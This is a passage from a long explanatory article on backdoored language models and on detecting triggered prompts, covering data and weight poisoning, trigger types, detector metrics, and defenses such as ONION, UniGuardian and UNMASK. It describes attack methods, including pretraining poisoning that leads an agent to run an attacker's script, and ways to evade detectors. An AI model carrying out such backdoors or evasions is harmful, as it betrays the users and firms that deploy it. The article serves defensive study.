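# Detecting backdoored prompts, and what changes when the attacker does not know the detector

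## What a backdoored prompt is, and what each side knows

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model otherwise answers normally, but the trigger makes it do something an attacker chose in advance, such as complying with a request it would usually refuse. A prompt that contains the trigger is called a backdoored prompt, or triggered prompt. A detector scores a prompt, a dataset or a model for signs of a backdoor and flags scores beyond a threshold.

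Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the idea from there to text classifiers, where a planted word could make the classifier return a label the attacker chose, and then to models that generate text. Text generation widened the range of behaviors an attacker could hide, which now includes jailbreaks (answers to harmful requests that the model should have refused), a slant for or against some subject, and code with an exploitable flaw.

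### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose a firm wants an assistant for its customers. It downloads a general-purpose model, buys several thousand example conversations from a data vendor, and fine-tunes the model on them, that is, continues training it on this smaller set. Then it puts the assistant on its website. But someone who contributed to the vendor's collection has altered a small share of the conversations.

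Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, break such an attack into three steps. The attacker secretly picks a trigger, typically something rare in ordinary text. The attacker then inserts it into a subset of the training examples and replaces the right answers with the ones they want. Finally somebody trains a model on the mixture, and in this case the firm does that itself without knowing it. Training searches for the model parameters θ that make this total as small as possible:

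Σ(clean) L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ(poisoned) L(f(x ⊕ τ; θ), y\*)

Here f is the model, L measures how far its output is from the answer in the data, y is the correct answer to input x, x ⊕ τ is an input with the trigger τ added, and y\* is the attacker's answer. Minimizing the first sum favors normal behavior, and minimizing the second favors the hidden behavior. The two sums cover different inputs, so a model can do well on both.

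The attacker may not need much poisoned data. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published what was then the largest study of poisoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that 250 documents reliably backdoored models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few. That backdoor only made the models produce nonsense, and earlier work suggests that more harmful behaviors are harder to plant.

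An attacker can also alter the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, instead of poisoning the training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, BadEdit, which needs only about 15 samples. The attacker publishes the altered model, or an adapter (a small file of add-on weights), for others to download. The firm's base model could therefore carry a backdoor before the firm buys any data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as two forms of the same supply-chain threat to coding agents.

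Some backdoors leave the weights untouched, so a scan of the weights cannot find them. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) covers chatbots that a third party has customized with written instructions, including a hidden rule about what to do when the trigger appears. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), the attacker also adds doctored examples. The rule and the examples sit in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

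### Kinds of trigger

The oldest kind of trigger in text is a rare word or an odd string of characters. A fixed sentence can also be a trigger, and it can read more naturally. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) classes both as explicit triggers. A person who knew an explicit trigger could point to it on the page. An implicit trigger is a property of the whole text, such as a grammatical construction or a writing style, and the attacker can rewrite a prompt to have it while keeping the meaning. The *backdoor pattern* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers both kinds, defining a trigger as a "transformation or insertion applied to a data sample".

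A topic can be a trigger too. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an attack that makes a model give slanted answers to any question about a subject the attacker chose, such as a political figure. An ordinary user with a sincere question may trigger it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of roughly 800 backdoored models. In some of them, mentioning a well-known person turns the model's tone negative. They trained others on several descriptions of a person, then used the person's name as the trigger. The name never appears in the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing.

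A trigger's wording can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) mentions attacks in which the trigger is a paraphrase by one particular language model. The backdoored model responds to that model's phrasing, so two triggered prompts may have no phrase in common. Li and colleagues conclude from this range of triggers that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditions than as one string. This makes a large difference to a detector, because a question about a politician doesn't stand out from normal text the way a string of odd characters does.

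### Where a detector can stand

The firm in the example has four places to put a detector. It can screen the purchased conversations before training, or examine the finished model before release. Once the assistant is running, the firm can check each prompt as it arrives and each output before the customer sees it.

Defenses at each place have different limits. Data screening can't catch a backdoor that came with the downloaded model. Whoever examines a finished model has to find a trigger without knowing what it looks like, and Hughes and colleagues argue that such an auditor often has no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no certainty that a backdoor exists. In their tests, no method reliably found every backdoor. An output check has to recognize the bad behavior, which is easier for a dangerous command than for a slightly unfair opinion. Off-the-shelf tools may also fail.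 In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. According to the paper's 2026 conference abstract, four guardrail models (separate models that screen for harmful content) and one defense based on the weights all failed to detect or prevent this behavior.

What follows mainly concerns the arriving prompt. It is the only place where the defender has the actual trigger, though mixed in with everything else the user wrote, and can still be warned before the model acts.

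### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two figures describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary tasks the model gets right when the trigger is absent. An attacker wants both to be high, since poor performance on ordinary tasks would attract attention.

A detector needs figures of its own. Suppose the firm tests one on 100 triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones:

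| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean prompts that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Some papers, including the survey by Cheng and colleagues, instead report the false acceptance rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that the detector misses (10% in the table). Their false rejection rate is the same as the false positive rate.

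Most detectors score each prompt and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold the defender chooses. A lower threshold catches more triggered prompts but also flags more innocent ones. Defenders often set the threshold by scoring a batch of clean prompts and choosing a value that about 5% of them would exceed. A big advantage of this method is that it requires no example of the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this with 50 clean prompts and checks the result on 50 others. With so few prompts, the check is coarse, because one extra false alarm moves the measured false alarm rate by two percentage points.

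AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of triggered prompts at the same false positive rate. For example, a detector that ranks 90% of triggered prompts above every clean prompt and the other 10% below every clean prompt has an AUROC of 0.9 and catches 90% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate. A detector whose scores for the two groups form overlapping bell curves of equal width can also have an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches only about 57% at that rate. Many papers therefore report the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate alongside the AUROC.

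### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

A detector's score on a test says little until one knows what the attacker in the test knew. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, work with three levels, which they take from earlier research:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data.
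- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself, with all its parameters.

Carlini and Wagner studied altered images that fool a classifier, and found that fully informed attackers could evade all ten detectors they examined. They describe the limited-knowledge attack as the hardest to mount because the attacker cannot test attempts on the detector.

The attacker in the firm's case fits none of these levels well. A contributor to a dataset may well expect some buyer to run a detector without knowing which type. This is less than limited knowledge but more than zero knowledge, because an attacker who expects a detector can prepare for several likely ones. An unknown downstream detector is one that a later user of the data or model picks and runs, and whose type the attacker does not know. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular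 defense it faces. NIST (2025) places adaptive attacks under white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge, and justifies studying them as a worst-case test. It describes black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, as the most practical kind.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In the example, the contributor fixes the trigger when they send the poisoned conversations to the vendor. The firm trains its assistant afterwards, and may choose a detector later still or replace it a year on. To change the trigger, the attacker would have to get new data into a new round of training. They can still choose when to use the trigger and what other text to put around it, and an attacker who planted the backdoor in written instructions may be able to rewrite them. The defender can also move first. If the vendor screens its data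 with a public tool, an attacker can test examples against it before submitting them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises this possibility for AI companies' own data filters, and suggests restricting who knows how the filter works.

Li and colleagues note that defenders usually don't know what form the trigger takes or which training samples contain it. They may have a small set of normal conversations or known harmful ones. If the defender's idea of harmful behavior doesn't match what the attacker planted, the defense can fail or even make things worse.

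### A backdoor from the open web

An experiment from October 2026 shows that an attacker can commit to a backdoor before the model's training begins. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who can only post text on the web and hope that it ends up in a model's pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. This attacker knows nothing about the model's design, later training or deployment. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The hidden behavior was to download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

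The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a family of ordinary file paths containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. On the largest model, the file paths succeeded 92.7% of the time and the rare string 10.5%.

Those figures depend on how one counts successes. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. They reasoned that an agent in use meets the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Per single try, the rates were 50.9% for the ordinary paths and 1.8% for the rare string. These single-try rates are the ones to compare with attack success rates from papers that run each prompt once. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of working,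 about 44% of them would succeed at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts.

Normal testing would not have exposed these models. Without the trigger, they never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of unpoisoned models. When the trigger is an ordinary path, the victim supplies it, so the attacker needs to control only the training data. This undercuts NIST's taxonomy, which holds that a backdoor attack also requires control of the inputs at the time of use. A detector that looks for strange text would find little to flag in such prompts. The team recommends checking the agent's commands before they run, but did not test that defense. The largest model was small by current standards, but the attack's success rate with ordinary paths rose with model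 size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

Researchers disagree about how well detectors can work against these attacks. Some think triggers leave measurable traces in the prompt's text, the model's responses or its internal activity. Others think no detector works against every backdoor, however well it does against the ones it was tested on. A third view is that an attacker who must choose a trigger before seeing the detector is at a disadvantage, even if a fully informed attacker would evade it.

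## The case for detection: signs in the text of the prompt

The simplest argument for detection is that triggers tend to be unusual text. A backdoor that fired on everyday prompts would show up in normal testing, so the attacker wants a trigger that ordinary users almost never type. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers who plan to enter the trigger themselves often pick a rare token for this reason. A program that has learned what people usually write should be able to flag such text, so a defender could search for it without knowing the trigger.

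### Perplexity of the whole prompt

A language model gives each next word a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how surprising a text is. For a text of m words, w₁ to wₘ, it is:

PPL = ( ∏ᵢ 1 / P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )^(1/m)

Each word contributes one divided by its probability, so an unlikely word contributes a large factor. Taking the m-th root averages over the length of the text. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

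A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure the perplexity of each prompt and flags prompts that score far above a batch of clean ones. It works less well on long prompts, because a single odd word changes their perplexity less. For example, inserting a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million into a ten-word sentence with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity to about 53, ignoring any effect on the words that follow. In a 200-word prompt with the same initial perplexity, the word raises it only to about 21, and a customer's typo or order number could easily do that.

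Wang and colleagues tried such a filter on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using the much older and smaller GPT-2 to compute perplexity. With rare words as triggers, it caught 52% of triggered prompts in a chat dataset but also flagged 35% of clean ones. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, it barely distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones, flagging at least 99% of the former and more than 97% of the latter.

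Surprisingly, the filter did better against a grammatical trigger, catching 63% of those prompts in the chat dataset at a false positive rate of 4%. This is probably because the attack used an automatic tool to force each prompt into a fixed sentence pattern, which produced clumsy text. The false positive rates vary so much between attacks that the thresholds probably differed too, which makes it hard to compare attacks precisely.

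Poisoned text can also be less surprising than clean text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, measured the perplexity of training inputs with three language models. The averages were 1.53, 2.96 and 2.63 for clean inputs, and 1.28, 1.93 and 1.75 for poisoned ones. A filter that discards the most surprising inputs would tend to discard clean ones. Deleting the trigger changed the averages by 0.06 at most. A defender could also flag unusually low perplexity, but it is unclear how well that would work, because averages don't show how much the two groups overlap.

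### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a more targeted check, which later papers still use as a standard comparison. ONION measures the perplexity p₀ of the full text, then deletes each word in turn and measures again. The suspicion score of word i is the drop in perplexity when that word is missing:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model. Suppose a customer's message reads "The soup was blarn cold when it arrived", where "blarn" stands for a trigger, and suppose its perplexity is 310. The numbers here are invented:

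| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 318 | −8 |
| soup | 342 | −32 |
| was | 395 | −85 |
| blarn | 62 | 248 |
| cold | 290 | 20 |
| when | 335 | −25 |
| it | 349 | −39 |
| arrived | 301 | 9 |

A threshold of 50 removes only "blarn", so the model receives a normal complaint about cold soup. Lowering the threshold to 15 would also remove "cold", which is the reason for the complaint. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting the model's accuracy on normal text.

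ONION compares a text with a shortened copy of itself, so it doesn't flag a prompt merely for being odd throughout. Dilution is still a problem, because deleting the nonsense word from the 200-word prompt above would lower the perplexity by only about 1, far below a threshold of 50.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on movie reviews, tweets and news articles, with five attacks. The table gives their results on movie reviews for BERT, a small language model then common for classifying text, which the team had fine-tuned on clean data after planting the backdoor:

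| Trigger | Attack success, before and after ONION | Clean accuracy, before and after ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.9%, 62.7% | 91.5%, 90.1% |
| Medium-frequency word | 94.0%, 29.2% | 91.0%, 89.2% |
| High-frequency word | 65.6%, 20.4% | 91.2%, 89.4% |
| Rare word, with a training method built to survive fine-tuning | 100%, 62.3% | 92.1%, 91.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.5%, 65.3% | 91.3%, 89.5% |

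Across all the tests, attack success fell by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one. Those are good results for such a simple method. But rare trigger words kept a much higher success rate than common ones, which is odd because they should have been the easiest to stop if rarity made triggers detectable.

In one of the rare-word tests, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered reviews, and the attack still worked on 18% of those. It worked on all of the other 222. ONION also deleted at least one word from 524 of 1,821 normal reviews. If a defender treated any deletion as an alarm, the true positive rate would be about 78% and the false positive rate about 29%, far above the 5% at which many papers compare detectors.

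Qi and colleagues meant ONION to clean text, though, and a wrong deletion rarely changes whether a review counts as positive. A wrong deletion matters more when an assistant has to carry out a request. Most of the normal words that ONION deleted were rare, and in a customer's message a rare word may well be a surname or a product code.

ONION has also done worse on newer models. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it caught 54% of rare-word prompts in the chat dataset with no false alarms, but less than 4% in the two sets of questions. They counted a prompt as caught only if the cleaned version no longer produced the malicious output.

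### Triggers without an odd word

A whole-sentence trigger is harder for ONION to catch, because deleting one word leaves the rest in place. *RAP* (2021) adds that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. Grammatical patterns and writing styles are harder still, since there may be no single word to delete. Wang and colleagues found that ONION caught 1% to 7% of prompts with a grammatical trigger, and 2% to 20% of prompts written in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), an attack based on emotional style still succeeded at least 98% of the time on news articles after ONION had cleaned them.

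These failures show a gap in the argument from rarity. A trigger can be rare as a whole even if each word is predictable from the words before it. Few customers write to a help desk in biblical prose, but a language model trained on a lot of it can predict each next word quite well. Some triggers also don't need to be rare. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who targets ordinary users picks common words.

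*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a project of Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, showed that the length of an input, rather than any of its words, can trigger a backdoor. Language models process each word's position as well as the word itself, so a backdoor can respond to length even when the text is ordinary. With ONION at the strictest setting they tried, the attack still worked 90.5% of the time, and the small drop occurred only because deleting words had made some inputs shorter. Wen and colleagues think such triggers can be detected. A defender who knew about them could send the model similar prompts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behavior.

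### Counting across a dataset

A natural phrase looks innocent in one prompt, but it looks less innocent when it turns up in 200 training examples that nearly all have the same answer. No check on a single prompt can see this. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned this idea into a filter for labeled training data. For each word and each label, they computed:

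z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples with the label, and p is the label's share in the whole dataset. A high z means the word and the label occur together far more often than chance would explain.

Suppose half of a collection of movie reviews are labeled "negative", and the phrase "as my neighbor says" appears in 200 reviews, 196 of them negative. Then p̂ is 0.98, and z is about 13.6. A phrase such as "last weekend", which appears in 200 reviews, 104 of them negative, has a z of about 0.6. But "boring" might well appear in 200 reviews, 180 of them negative, which gives a z of about 11.3 without any attack. The cutoff therefore has to be extreme. He et al. looked for words whose scores were about 18 standard deviations from the average score, and discarded the examples that paired such a word with its suspicious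 label.

They tested this on four datasets in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. Counting single words found every example poisoned with rare words or a fixed sentence. On three of the datasets, it also missed at most 1.2% of the examples with a grammatical trigger, probably because a sentence pattern brings certain ordinary words with it. On the fourth, a set of news articles, it missed 26%. The filter also threw out up to 26.5% of the clean examples.

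The team then added a count of grammatical structures and trained new models on the remaining data. On movie reviews, the success rate of the fixed-sentence attack fell from 100% to 3.4%. When they cleaned the training data with ONION instead, the rate stayed at 100%.

The two papers report different results from using ONION to clean training data poisoned with rare words. On movie reviews, Qi and colleagues cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 13%, but He and colleagues found that it stayed at 100%. This may be partly because He and colleagues inserted several rare words into each poisoned example, while Qi and colleagues inserted only one.

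Even a very good data filter can fail to stop the attack. On the news articles, the combined count found about 93% of the examples with a grammatical trigger, yet the new model's backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. The poisoned examples the count missed were a small share of the training data, but they were enough to create the backdoor. When screening data, the number of poisoned examples that get through therefore matters as well as the detection rate.

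The method of He and colleagues also relies on a short list of labels, whereas the answers in an assistant's training conversations are free text. *Detection and Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for words that recur in malicious inputs, though its reported tests also used movie reviews. Counting words can't find a trigger that is absent from the training data, like the name that Hughes and colleagues kept out of theirs. It is also less reliable when few examples are poisoned. When He and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the movie reviews with the grammatical trigger, the word count missed 17% of the poisoned reviews, compared with about 1% at higher poisoning rates.

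### Rewriting the prompt

A defender can also try to destroy the trigger without finding it. They can have another language model paraphrase each prompt before it reaches the assistant, or use round-trip translation, which translates the prompt into a second language and back. Both methods are meant to keep the meaning but change the exact wording. The message about the soup might come back as "The soup was already cold on arrival", without "blarn", although a translator may copy an unknown word unchanged, as it would a name.

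Paraphrasing works less well the more closely the trigger is tied to the prompt's meaning. A plain paraphrase can remove a rare word or a biblical style, but it has to keep the subject of a question, so a trigger that is a topic survives. A faithful paraphrase would also preserve the file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers, because an agent needs the exact path to do its work. If the trigger is one language model's phrasing, a defender who happened to paraphrase with that model would add the trigger to every prompt.

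Adding a grammatical trigger can make a text lose some of its meaning. He and colleagues automatically paraphrased texts to create the trigger, then showed the results to models without a backdoor. Such a model labeled 59% of the paraphrased offensive tweets as not offensive, compared with 33% of offensive tweets that had only gained some rare words. For movie reviews, the error rates were 17% and 9%. He and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases damaged the original texts, though paraphrasing did no such harm on a question-answering dataset.

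That tool forced every text into one sentence pattern, so a current language model without that restriction would probably do less damage. But some requests depend on their exact wording, however good the paraphrase is. The assistant needs the original mistakes to help a customer with the grammar of a letter, and the code as written to help a programmer. The defender can avoid this problem by keeping the original prompt and comparing the model's responses to both versions, which makes rewriting a kind of perturbation test.

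### What text filters do well

Text filters remain useful against crude triggers, such as a nonsense word in a short message or a fixed sentence repeated throughout a labeled dataset. They need no example of the trigger and no access to the protected model's internals, so a firm can put them in front of a model it only rents.

These checks also take fairly little time and memory. Wang and colleagues measured an average response time of 5.4 seconds with no defense, 7.3 seconds with the whole-prompt perplexity filter and 10.9 seconds with ONION. Each filter added about 1.3 gigabytes of graphics memory to the 33 the model already used. ONION scores a prompt once for every word plus once for the whole, so longer prompts take more time. Counting happens before training, so it doesn't delay customers.

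The false alarms are a reason not to refuse a prompt based on its perplexity score alone. A firm could instead use the score to choose prompts for a slower check, such as varying the prompt and watching how the model responds.

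## The case for detection: signs in how the model responds

A trigger has to change what the model does, however ordinary it looks, and a defender can measure that change. If a few words decide the whole answer, hiding them should change it a lot, while hiding other words should change it very little. The same reasoning applies to triggers that are natural phrases that text filters miss. But harmless words also influence answers, so a detector has to distinguish a trigger's influence from theirs.

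### Early tests on classifiers

STRIP (2019), originally a defense for image classifiers, alters an input many times and measures whether the prediction moves. In a text version, the defender replaces some of the words in each copy with words from other texts. The model labels each copy, and the defender computes the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to label y. Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages into complaints and praise. If the defender swaps half the words of an ordinary complaint, the model may give each label a probability near 50%, an entropy of about 1 bit. If the message contains a trigger for "praise", altered copies that keep the trigger may still get that label with 99% probability, an entropy of about 0.08 bits. STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy across the altered copies is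 unusually low.

Swapping words can also expose a grammatical trigger, because an altered copy of the text can lose its original meaning but keep the sentence pattern. In *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025) found clear differences in entropy between clean texts and texts with word, sentence or grammatical triggers. STRIP failed to detect writing-style triggers, probably because a style depends on many words and swapping half of them weakens it.

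RAP (2021) adds a single word to a text and checks how much the model's confidence falls. The defender first adjusts the numbers that represent this word inside the model, until adding it to clean texts lowers confidence in one chosen label by a set amount, say from 95% to 75%. If a text contains a trigger, the trigger's effect is so strong that the added word might lower confidence only from 99.9% to 99.5%. An unusually small drop therefore suggests that the text contains a trigger.

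RAP needs a label to train the word against and a probability for that label to check afterwards, but open-ended text has neither. An assistant could answer a complaint about cold soup in thousands of acceptable ways, each with a tiny probability, and a slight rewording changes those probabilities even if the meaning stays the same. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) tested RAP on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. With a rare-word trigger and movie reviews, its AUROC was 0.92 when they planted the backdoor through an adapter, but only 0.62 when they retrained all the weights. On models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, RAP ran out of memory.

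STRIP did even worse on generated text. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.55 for an adapted version, which caught at most 7% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate.

### Hiding one word at a time

Newer methods compare the probabilities of possible replies before and after hiding part of the prompt. Suppose the firm's assistant has a backdoor that approves a refund whenever a message contains "blarn", the made-up trigger from the soup complaint. To keep the example small, consider only the first word of the reply and sort the possibilities into "Approved", "Sorry" and anything else. A common measure of how far the probabilities have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

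D = Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability of reply word w given the full message, and q(w) is its probability with one word of the message hidden. These numbers are invented:

| Word hidden | "Approved" | "Sorry" | Anything else | Shift D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – |
| The, was, when or it | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| soup | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
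| blarn | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 3.272 |
| cold | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| arrived | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Hiding "blarn" changes the reply hundreds of times more than hiding any other word. The calculation does not depend on how rare the word is, so the same test could expose a common word that controlled the reply.

The assistant would normally begin its reply to the clean message "The soup was very cold when it arrived" with "Sorry". Hiding "cold" removes the reason for the complaint. If the three probabilities change from 0.03, 0.85 and 0.12 to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, the shift is 0.44, well below 3.27. But other innocent requests depend much more on one word. If a customer asks for the French translation of a single word, hiding that word changes almost everything about the reply.

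### UniGuardian

Lin and colleagues built UniGuardian for ordinary language models, which write from left to right. It works as follows:

1. The model generates a reply to the full prompt.
2. The detector makes two copies of the prompt for every word in it, and hides a few randomly chosen words in each copy. A prompt of 118 words yields 236 copies, each with about four hidden words.
3. The model processes each copy followed by the original reply. Keeping the reply fixed means that any difference comes from the hidden words.
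4. For each copy, the detector measures how much the model's token scores have changed.
5. It compares the copies with one another, and the most extreme change becomes the prompt's suspicion score.

The measure in the fourth step is:

Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(L_bⱼ))²

Lᵢⱼ and L_bⱼ are the model's raw scores at reply position j for copy i and for the full prompt, σ maps each score to the range from 0 to 1, and k is the length of the reply.

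Lin and colleagues describe the fifth step as computing a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations. In the soup example, the largest z-score is about 2.6 for the triggered message, and also about 2.6 for the clean one if no word except "cold" shifts the reply by more than 0.03. An ordinary z-score over eight copies can't exceed √7, so any short prompt with one dominant word scores close to the maximum. Some of the published suspicion scores exceed 4,000, which an ordinary z-score over a few hundred copies can't reach, so the software must standardize the shifts in some other way.

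To test the method, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse any request that contained the trigger, which was either a rare word or a short sentence. On movie reviews, open questions and text messages, UniGuardian's AUROC ranged from 0.936 to 0.999. They left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the refusal, so these figures cover only attacks that worked.

This attack may have been easy to spot because a refusal to classify a harmless movie review looks wrong to almost any reader. A much simpler method shows a language model the prompt and the reply and asks whether to allow the prompt. It had AUROCs from 0.755 to 0.963.

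The team also tested a backdoor in written instructions, a rule to refuse any math problem containing a certain word. Here they hid each trigger word once, as in the soup example. The AUROC was 0.934 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.959 on a 70-billion-parameter model. ONION matched it on the smaller model but fell to 0.832 on the larger one.

A harder case is a backdoor with two trigger words, either of which can activate it. If a prompt contains both, hiding one leaves the other to control the reply. Random hiding would cover both words in only about one in five copies of a 118-word prompt. UniGuardian's AUROC was still at least 0.984 in a test of this kind of backdoor. About a third of the triggered prompts contained both words, so with an AUROC that high, hiding just one probably weakened the backdoor enough to notice.

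The paper's adaptive test used harmful requests that another model had rephrased to look innocent. UniGuardian's AUROC on these was 0.67, against 0.81 for simply asking a language model. This result is weak evidence of how well UniGuardian would detect a backdoor designed to evade it. Lin and colleagues also place prompts rewritten entirely in another style outside the method's scope, because the trigger is not confined to a small group of words.

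### UNMASK adds a second sign

UNMASK, the detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, deals more directly with harmless words that affect the model's response. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in several words of the answer at a time. They can also predict a hidden word in the prompt from the words on both sides of it. UNMASK uses both abilities to give each token two scores.

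The first score is influence. The detector hides the token, has the model make a first prediction for all 128 positions in the answer, and averages the five largest shifts, using the same divergence as in the soup example. The second score is independence:

Ind = m / (m + c)

Here c is the token's probability given the rest of the prompt, and m is its probability when the whole prompt is hidden. If a token fits its surroundings, c is much larger than m, so its independence is close to zero. The token's suspicion score is its influence multiplied by its independence, and the detector uses the highest score in a prompt to decide whether to flag it.

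In the clean soup message, "cold" might have a probability of 5% given the other words and 0.05% without them. Its independence is then about 0.01, which reduces its score from 0.44 to 0.004. The rest of the triggered message doesn't make "blarn" more likely, so the independence of "blarn" is at least 0.5 and its score stays above 1.6.

Either score can fail when used alone. On one backdoor that inserted unwanted content, the influence score alone had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing, while the product of the two scores reached 0.985.

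The team tested 40 backdoored models, each with 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger. This pairing keeps a detector from succeeding just by noticing a difference in subject. UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average at a 5% false positive rate. The best of seven older methods that the team adapted to these models caught 54.8%.

UNMASK sets its threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts. If future clean prompts resemble those 50, a new one has a 3 in 51 chance, or 5.9%, of scoring higher. On unpoisoned models, the measured false positive rates were 5.2% to 7.6%, close to that prediction. These rates are averages, but a defender normally calibrates only once. With 50 prompts, about nine calibrations in ten would produce a true false positive rate between 2% and 12%, so a larger clean set would be worth collecting.

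*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* also describes several attempts to defeat the detector, UNMASK. Some used common words as triggers, including words that appeared in 15% or 23% of normal coding requests. UNMASK caught every prompt with one of these triggers, at a 5% false positive rate. However, the attacker had put the words at the start of the prompt, where they may have had little to do with what followed, and a word that is common in a dataset isn't necessarily predictable in a particular place. Triggers of two or three words were sometimes harder to detect, and in the worst case UNMASK caught 61%.

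The most direct attack trained the model to keep its first predictions the same with and without the trigger, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%. This is good evidence that a trigger can't control the answer without leaving a measurable shift. It comes from only one backdoor in one model, though, and the paper's appendix gives a theoretical case in which the finished answers differ but the first predictions for each position do not.

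These backdoor tests did not include a topic trigger for either UniGuardian or UNMASK. If someone asks about a politician, the politician's name should control the answer even in a clean model. The name may also fit the surrounding text well. Both of UNMASK's scores would then be similar with and without a backdoor, and a defender would need another way to tell that the answer was slanted.

### The curvature test

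Peng and colleagues also alter the input many times, but they score the altered texts with an independent language model and never run the suspect model. Their test is therefore closer to a text filter than to a measurement of how much the trigger controls the model, and a firm could use it on training data before a backdoored model exists.

The detector hides about 10% of a text's words, has a fill-in-the-blank model replace them, and repeats this about 50 times. Then it computes:

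d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the original text, x̃ is an altered copy, p is the probability that a small model such as GPT-2 gives to a text, and d measures how much more probable x is than its altered copies. For ordinary text, d tends to be large because changing a few words makes the text less probable. Text with a trigger is often already awkward, so the same changes lower its probability less. The detector divides d by a measure of how much the copies vary and flags texts with a low result.

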